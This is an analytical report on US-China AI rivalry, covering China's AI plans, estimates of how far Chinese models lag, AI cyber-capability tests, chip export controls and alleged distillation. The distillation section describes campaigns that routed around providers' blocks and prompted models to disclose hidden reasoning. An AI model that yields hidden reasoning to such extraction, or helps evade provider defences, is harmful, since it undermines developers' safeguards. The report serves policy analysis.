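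Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, nevertheless argued in September that the balance favours attackers, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This is partly because defenders have more to lose from mistakes. If a hospital's agent crashes a server, the hospital may have to cancel surgery, whereas a criminal whose agent crashes a victim's server loses only a target. Defenders also depend on other people. A software maker can fix a flaw in a day, but the fix doesn't protect customers until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look.

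Anthropic describes another disadvantage for defenders in its account of the Russian group. Hackers used to lose time and money replacing their tools once defenders learned to recognise them. AI makes replacing them quick and cheap, so capable attackers can, "at least in theory", keep ahead of detection systems.

The December test cannot settle the argument, because Zero Energy had no active defenders, with or without AI. The test also does not measure the advantage defenders would gain if the companies that build the best models gave them early access. For now, the danger is greatest for organisations that are slow to install fixes. Horne expected attacks to rise because attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that people had "tolerated for far too long", not because AI had created new ways in.

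## China's aim to lead in AI by 2030 and the size of the gap

The 2030 date that the agencies give for China's goal of leading in AI very probably comes from a plan the Chinese government published in 2017, so their claim rests at least partly on announced policy. Several research groups have tried to determine how close China is to that goal by measuring how many months Chinese models trail American ones.

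### What the 2017 plan promises

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goals come in three stages, quoted here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| By | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
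| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | "world-leading levels", with China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

"Displace the U.S." is the American agencies' wording, as China's stated goals do not mention a rival. The inference is still defensible, because several countries can be at a world-leading level but only one can be the primary centre. If that is now the United States, China would have to take its place. The State Council also wrote openly about international competition and about building "China's first-mover advantage", an advantage the American agencies claim for the United States.

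But the inference depends heavily on the word "primary". The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean "a major AI innovation centre". China could reach that goal with the United States still ahead. The date and the ambition to reach the top level are on the public record, but the agencies inferred the intention to push the United States out of first place and did not mark it as an inference.

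Much of the plan concerns domestic matters, such as an ageing population, medical care, city management and the courts. It also lists among China's weaknesses in 2017 a lack of major original results, high-end chips and first-rate researchers. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes a private boom already under way, with chatbot start-ups courting investors and advertisements for AI-taught English on the Shanghai metro, so the enthusiasm for AI did not start with officials.

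China's financial targets were a poor test of leadership in AI. In January 2026, China's industry ministry estimated that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. By that estimate, China met its 2030 target for the industry's size five years early, but the best models were still American.

### The newer policies are about use

In August 2025 the State Council added a policy called AI Plus to get AI into factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council did not explain how officials would measure this rate, so they will have some freedom in deciding whether the targets have been met.

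The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which China's parliament approved in March 2026, ends in the same year as the 2017 plan. In its October 2025 guidelines for the new plan, the Communist Party endorsed AI Plus and called on China to seize the commanding heights of AI's application in industry. In 2017 the State Council had applied the same military metaphor to AI technology itself. The change suggests that Beijing now cares at least as much about using AI widely as about inventing it. The agencies similarly remark that China is driving "adoption at scale".

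### How analysts turn a gap into months

A statement such as "China is three months behind" means that a Chinese model reached a certain score on a set of tests three months after an American model first did.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September, so the gap was "about three months".

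The same two models give other figures if the lag is measured to a different date. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. All three figures are correct. The 52 and 64 days measure how long Moonshot took to catch up with a particular American model, while the 93 days measure how old China's best published work was in December, a number that rises by one every day until a Chinese company releases something better.

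Raschka compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This is not quite the same as comparing the United States with China. If a Chinese company has a stronger model that it keeps closed, the national gap is smaller than his figure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. Among open-weight models, China was ahead by about three months.

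### Why other estimates are longer

Most other measurements put the lag at between four and eight months. Epoch AI, a research group, compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests individual Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026), and in July it rated GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, estimate the lag in hacking ability alone.

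| Measured by | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

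Part of the spread comes from differences in date and model. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out half a year before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a new release can shorten the lag immediately. The choice of tests also matters. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

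CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the pupils are models. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, its chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of success on any given task were about twelve times as high. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

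The gap varied widely by subject. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one university mathematics competition, so an index made up of those problems would have shown no lag. On abstract puzzles from a partly secret set, GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent and V4 Pro 46 per cent. On a secret programming test, they scored 78 and 44 per cent.

Chinese models generally look further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The most likely reason is that answers to public tests end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to widely quoted tests. American companies can do that too, so it explains the difference only if Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it. Private tests may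 also cover skills in which American models are stronger.

CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, at least for the model CAISI tested, because CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which DeepSeek had no obligation to do. But CAISI is not neutral. It describes itself as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and outsiders cannot check its secret tests.

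Some tests also become useless as models improve, so SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* uses a separate set of benchmarks for each period. In the earliest period, the American GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while the best-known open model at the time, Meta's Llama 2, scored 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within 1.4 points of GPT-4o (94.1 against 95.5), but GPT-4o did not remain the leading model for long.

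### Why the cyber gap is wider

Barry's estimate of the gap in hacking is about twice Raschka's estimate of the gap in general ability. Barry made his estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and that model might have shortened the gap. But according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Cyber tests of the released model therefore don't measure the most capable version Moonshot could have built.

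The American models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also made a jump in this field in April 2026 that AISI counts among the biggest it has seen. The earlier Kimi K3 was clearly weaker when British and American testers examined it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on a test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. On the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

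However, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A model that lags by several months can still be quite dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### What unreleased models do to the figures

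All of these estimates compare published models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this point in a political argument after the July tests. He wrote that "the panic over Kimi must stop" and that the gap is wider if it includes what American companies have in their laboratories, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026).

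He is right about the direction only if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do. Suppose an American company finishes a model in May and releases it in September, and a Chinese company releases an equal one in November. The published lag is two months, but the true lag is six months if the Chinese company released its model as soon as it was ready, or five if it waited a month. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well enough to correct the figures, although the intelligence agencies may know more than most.

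When an American company withholds a strong model because it is dangerous, China looks closer to the United States in AI than it is. The American lead is still real because the company can use the model for its own research, but customers and allies get nothing from the model while it is withheld.

### Whether China is catching up

On its cyber tests, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. Raschka's figures for Chinese releases also fell, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figures cover only a few prominent models, but both sources show the lag shrinking.

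A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because the frontier is now moving faster. The blogger thezvi, who guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, wrote that "the months are denser now." AISI's estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing allow a rough check. At the late 2025 doubling time of eight months, an eight-month lag meant that the best closed models could do tasks twice as long. At the February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of five and a half months means tasks about 2.25 times as long, so the gap in ability hardly changed even though the lag shrank by almost a third.

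Even a short lag, if it persists, would also keep China from being first on this measure in 2030. To lead, a Chinese company would have to release a model better than every American one, and that has not happened yet on any of these measurements. China came closest in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to Willison. It ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 on the Progress Index, against Kimi's 337.

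The claim that China is the "most capable competitor" is much easier to support. The leading models in all of these comparisons are American or Chinese, so the agencies would have reached the same ranking using almost any of these measures. China also does not depend on one company, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have each held the national lead at some point in the past two years. CAISI (2025) remarked on the "growing depth" of China's AI sector when it tested an earlier Kimi model.

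### Testing "adoption at scale"

The agencies give no figures for the four advantages they credit to China: talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Published figures vary in quality.

Talent is the best documented of China's strengths in AI. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which classified researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 47 per cent of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China. Of that top fifth, 28 per cent worked in China and 42 per cent in the United States. The share working in China had been 11 per cent three years earlier, so China was keeping or winning back far more of its graduates. The pool of Chinese-trained researchers is as large as the agencies suggest, but many of them were working in the United States. The survey predates the boom in generative AI, so the balance may have changed.

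Data is the hardest advantage to measure. One proxy is the number of users, because companies can improve their models by learning from how people use them. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025, far more than the entire US population. Developers get much less usage data from open-weight models used abroad because, as AISI points out, anyone can host such a model privately without sending data back to the developer.

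Government money gives China an advantage, but it is small compared with private investment in American AI. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones. China's state banks, cities and provinces also spend money on AI, so the fund is only part of the public spending. Chinese AI companies can now raise money on the stock market too. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, but by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, nearly ten times its value when it went public.

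Evidence on foreign partnerships consists mostly of declarations, which do not show that anyone abroad uses Chinese AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and at the city's AI conference a year later it spoke of helping the Global South bridge the digital divide.

The agencies left computing power, where China is much weaker, out of their list. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

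### Chinese models abroad

Downloads are better evidence of adoption than agreements are. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study by researchers from MIT and the platform Hugging Face, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. Download counts are only a rough measure of use, because someone may download a model repeatedly without running it, and a hosting company may serve thousands of people from a single download.

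Americans use these models too. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy", though much of that use was hard to track. It says the models are used because they are cheap, companies can adapt them, and they are nearly as good as the best. It also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. Eleven days after the report, Amazon released Ergo, which partly fills that gap.

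Chinese models have a large price advantage over America's premium models and a much smaller one over its cheap models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found prices up to 17 times lower than for similar American models, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an annotated Chinese translation of its report. The difference was larger in AISI's cyber tests. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 cents. But when CAISI compared the same DeepSeek model with a small American one of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Moonshot charges as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol.

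The committee sees a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital, and compares it with the spread of Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The comparison fits the route into the market better than it fits dependence, because a developer cannot withdraw or change an open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it. Beijing therefore could not switch it off in a crisis. Customers could still come to depend on future versions, and the committee also warns that a model may have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss.

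Moonshot also has a less sinister reason to give its weights away. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's capacity would allow. Companies may publish weights because they are short of chips, while the state favours the practice for strategic reasons.

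### One race, several races, or none

The agencies treat "global AI leader" as a single position, as do many people in Washington. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Michael Froman and Chris McGuire discuss how the United States could keep its technological advantage, and judge Kimi K3 largely by how close it comes to the best American models. The case for this view is that the best model can do things no other model can. AISI describes the cyber gap as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available to everyone. A country without those models doesn't get that time. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow by itself.

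A writer in The Cipher Brief objects that the military that adopts AI fastest will win, not the one with the best model. The measured lag gives this argument some support. If the lag is three to eight months and an army takes two years to adopt a new system, an army with faster procurement could be using the better AI in wartime even if its country's companies are behind. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, where a few people can put a new model to use in an afternoon.

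Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* holds that constraints on China's AI industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than building the most capable model. The AI Plus targets support this, because they concern the use of AI and none of them requires the world's best model. China's lead in open-weight models supports it too. On this view, the lag in months measures a race that China has only partly entered, and the United States could win that race while much of the world runs on Chinese software. However, some Chinese companies may be competing in other areas because they lack the chips to build the best model. Moonshot published benchmarks comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro directly with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it does care who has the best model.

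Others expect China's energy and industry to give it the lead. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has the world's largest manufacturing sector, so it can power more data centres and use AI in more factories. Chinese models are already moving into manufacturing, energy and cars, according to the think tank's report in Huxiu. But data centres also need chips, and China has had only a tenth of the world's new AI computing capacity. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-term course of open models "more of an economics question" than one of ability, and argues that people tell the simple story of China's certain victory because it spreads easily. Even if energy and industry do eventually put China ahead, this may happen closer to 2040 than 2030.

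A last group objects to calling it a race at all. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) argues that such talk can do harm, because people who believe they are in a race cut corners on safety and stop listening to one another. Sacks gave a good example of this in July, when he concluded from the finding that American models were ahead that the United States would keep winning as long as it did not sabotage itself with unnecessary rules. He could have argued for the same policy if the tests had shown American models behind. The Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) describes both countries as still racing while they voice concern about the risks.

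The rivalry exists whatever people call it. China's State Council was writing about seizing the strategic initiative in 2017, and a more tactful American report would not have stopped Moonshot from training Kimi. But governments react to each other's stated aims, and the choice of words can change which aim they react to. An official who reads that China "aims to displace the U.S." has a reason to treat every Chinese advance as an American loss, while one who reads that it wants to be "a major AI innovation centre" has only a competitor to deal with.

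## Advanced chips and the copying of American models

China's shortage of computing power is mainly a shortage of advanced chips. The agencies write that these chips "underpin the most advanced AI R&D", but on the AI page they don't say how many China has or mention the American export controls that limit its supply. They also leave out distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which American officials say Chinese companies use to reduce the computing and research they need.

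### What the chips do

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token, a short piece of text, and then adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it would have predicted better. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips do thousands of these multiplications at once. A common rule of thumb for the total number of operations is

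C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages roughly 400 trillion a second in practice. If no time is lost in coordinating the chips, 10,000 of them finish the job in about 52 days, and 1,000 of them take 17 months. The smaller cluster could produce the same model, but it would be out of date on arrival. The agencies' phrase about "speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible" is therefore fair.

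Companies also need chips to run experiments before a big training run and to answer customers. An answer takes only about 2 × N operations per token, but a popular model generates a huge number of tokens. The chip must also fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so AI chips combine fast calculation with very fast memory and fast links to other chips. A company with too few chips has to choose between research and customers, as Moonshot did when it stopped accepting subscribers for Kimi K3.

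### Why so few places make them

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines. A new chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and keeping the share of faulty chips low takes years of experience.

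The agencies correctly credit the United States with leadership in chip design, but the country still relies on Taiwan for most of the manufacturing. Its advantage in the use of chips is large. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing capacity as China since 2022. If that estimate counts chips by location, it understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in other countries.

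### What the 2026 edition leaves out

The 2025 edition gave much more detail on China's own chip production. ODNI reported that China had made progress with 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining. The number refers to a manufacturing generation, and chips with smaller numbers fit more transistors in the same space. Nvidia's current AI chips belong to the 4- and 3-nanometre generations.

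China made its 7-nanometre chips on older deep ultraviolet machines that it had already acquired. These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so a factory must expose the same layer several times to draw equally fine lines. Each extra exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned, which ruins some chips. The agencies therefore expected China to struggle to make these chips in high quality and large numbers without EUV machines, although its researchers were exploring ways to reach 3 nanometres with the older ones.

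China is strongest in legacy chips, those of the 28-nanometre generation and older. It had 39.3 per cent of the world's capacity for them, and the agencies expected it to add more through 2028 than all other countries combined. Cars, factories and many military systems need these chips, though nobody trains leading AI models on them. The agencies also reported that in December 2024 China responded to American controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chipmaking. The two countries thus depend on each other, which the 2026 edition's AI page does not mention.

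The agencies also changed their wording on Taiwan. In 2025 they wrote that a conflict between China and Taiwan "would disrupt" American access to trade and semiconductor technology, but in 2026 they wrote only that it "may disrupt" it. Read literally, this is a big change, from a certain consequence of war to a possible one. It is hard to defend, because TSMC's new factories in Arizona do not come close to replacing those in Taiwan.

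The change to "may" is poor evidence that the agencies now worry less about chips from Taiwan, because another sentence in the same paragraph became stronger. Two sentences later, ODNI writes that even without American involvement, US and global interests "would face significant and costly consequences, with tech supply chains disrupted". The 2025 version of that sentence said "would likely" and did not mention supply chains.

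### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security classifies chips by performance and decides which exports need a licence based on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can also need an American licence if its makers used American technology or equipment, as practically all makers of advanced chips do.

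The United States began restricting China's access to advanced computing in this way in October 2022 and has tightened the rules since, "albeit in fits and starts", in the words of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

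For years the controls governed where a chip went but largely ignored who used it, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The document also says, rather unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

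A seller now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Training the model in the example above on that many chips would take almost two years.

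Several other provisions matter:

- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Sellers need a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the government considers likely places for diversion to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt.
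- Factories have fewer ways to show that a chip ordered by an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. This makes it harder to order such chips through a front company.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A Chinese company might therefore stay within it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. That would be enough for answering customers' queries and for small experiments, but a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January.

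Congress may go further. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that on 3 December lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill. Proposals they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. The short life of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that a law would last longer than a rule, but a law would also be harder to correct if it hurt American companies more than Chinese ones.

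### The case that controls slow China

The best recent evidence comes from Moonshot. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Its next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until the middle of 2027.

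A longer interval between releases would soon widen the measured gap with American models. If Moonshot's new models were still about two months behind at release, its lag would peak at 14 months instead of eight. Other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime, so the national gap would be smaller. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

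These are expectations, and they depend on a complete loss of access that had not happened by late November. The Reuters report also gives the example of Z.AI, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. The model was late, and one source said the new restrictions could push it into 2027. But the rule took effect on 19 November, with a 90-day grace period for existing services, so it can hardly explain why training had not finished by then, though it may well prolong the delay.

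### The case that they speed self-reliance

Opponents of the export controls argue that the controls give China a reason to make its own advanced chips. A Chinese developer that could get Nvidia's chips would have little interest in slower domestic ones. Without access to Nvidia's, it has to buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier, which gains income and engineering experience as a result. The assessment lends some support to this argument in its statements about China's efforts to depend less on the United States and about other powers' response to the American lead.

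Neither statement is about the effect of export controls, though, and China wanted its own chips long before the first of these controls in 2022. The State Council's 2017 AI plan already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. The controls probably made that ambition more urgent and secured customers for Chinese chips that would otherwise have sold badly.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different periods. The controls are likely to slow China in the next few years, since it can't quickly develop a substitute for EUV machines, however much it spends. Over a decade or more, they could leave China with a chip industry that American policy can no longer affect. The short-term effect matters more for the 2030 goal.

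Chinese models have come closer to American ones despite the controls, but with the help of rented foreign chips and, if American officials are right, of American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes renting chips and copying models as tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. Washington and the American companies are now trying to cut off both, so the record so far is a poor guide to how Chinese companies would do without them. If their releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

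### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a more capable "teacher". When the teacher belongs to another company and is available only as a paid service, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares a large number of questions that call for it.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get that.
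3. It throws out the bad answers. For programming this is easy, because a computer can run the code and see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student, finds out what it still does badly, and writes new questions.

In step 4 the developer adjusts the student to make the following quantity as small as possible, where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer:

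L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. L is small when the student would have generated nearly the same answer. A developer that owns both models can train the student better by using the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. An outsider usually sees only the text the teacher generates.

Distillation is common and often legitimate, as Just Security explains in its account of campaigns against American models that became public in February 2026. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Those campaigns were adversarial because they used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded defences. A single question from a distiller may look exactly like one from a customer, so companies have to judge by the volume and pattern of requests.

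Distillation is also different from stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters:

| | Ordinary use | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gets | Answers | Answers that serve as training data | The model itself |
| How | A normal account | Many requests, often through disguised accounts | A break-in or an insider |
| Result | A finished task | A partial imitation of some skills | An exact copy with every skill |
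| What it still takes | Nothing | A capable model and chips to train it | Chips to run it |

A company that distils another developer's model still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train and run it. Distillation saves the company much of the trial and error the other developer needed to learn how to produce good answers, so it can reduce the effect of chip controls but not eliminate it.

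### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, without the detail on each company.

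| Company | When | Main American models named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

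The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers and "transfer stations", which are grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. If a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, some prompts included a request to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer the model had just given. This reasoning, which developers often hide from customers, is especially useful for training a student model.

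The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The quantities they give can't show whether this is true. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But a small set of excellent worked answers can improve a model's reasoning far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. Showing that distillation is the core would require comparing models trained with and without it.

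The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report does say that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but adding the price of the copied answers would hardly change it. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for the output of its mid-range models in 2025, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. Distillation would mainly have saved DeepSeek the expense of developing a model able to write those answers.

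### How good the evidence is

Some details in the lists of models are wrong or at least confusing. The agencies name 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published improved versions of both models later that year, which could explain most of the list. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

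Moonshot's list has 18 entries, a number that CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* repeats. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the official name and the nickname of the same model. Another, GPT-oss-20b, is an OpenAI open-weight model, so it is hardly restricted technology. These slips suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against public release dates, which is a reason to be cautious about details that outsiders cannot check, but they do not mean that the campaigns never happened.

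Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, but these may not be independent evidence, because the companies hold the records of who used their models and may be the agencies' main source.

The Annual Threat Assessment says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the intelligence agencies' own scale, "likely" would mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. As The Next Web points out, being aware of the campaigns is a much weaker charge than directing them. Chinese officials could have learned of the practice from the news once American companies had made their accusations public.

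The advisory is also hard to reconcile with the March assessment, in which the intelligence community's list of China's methods in AI did not include copying. Six months later the NSA and the FBI, which both belong to that community, called the copying of American models the core of six leading Chinese companies' strategy. The two documents do not directly contradict each other, because the assessment was describing how China spreads AI rather than how its companies build models. But the campaigns that became public in February were known before the assessment's cut-off date, and they belonged on its page about China's rivalry with the United States in AI.

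### China's answer and the problem of defence

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said China's AI development resulted from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to let models learn from one another, in a statement quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

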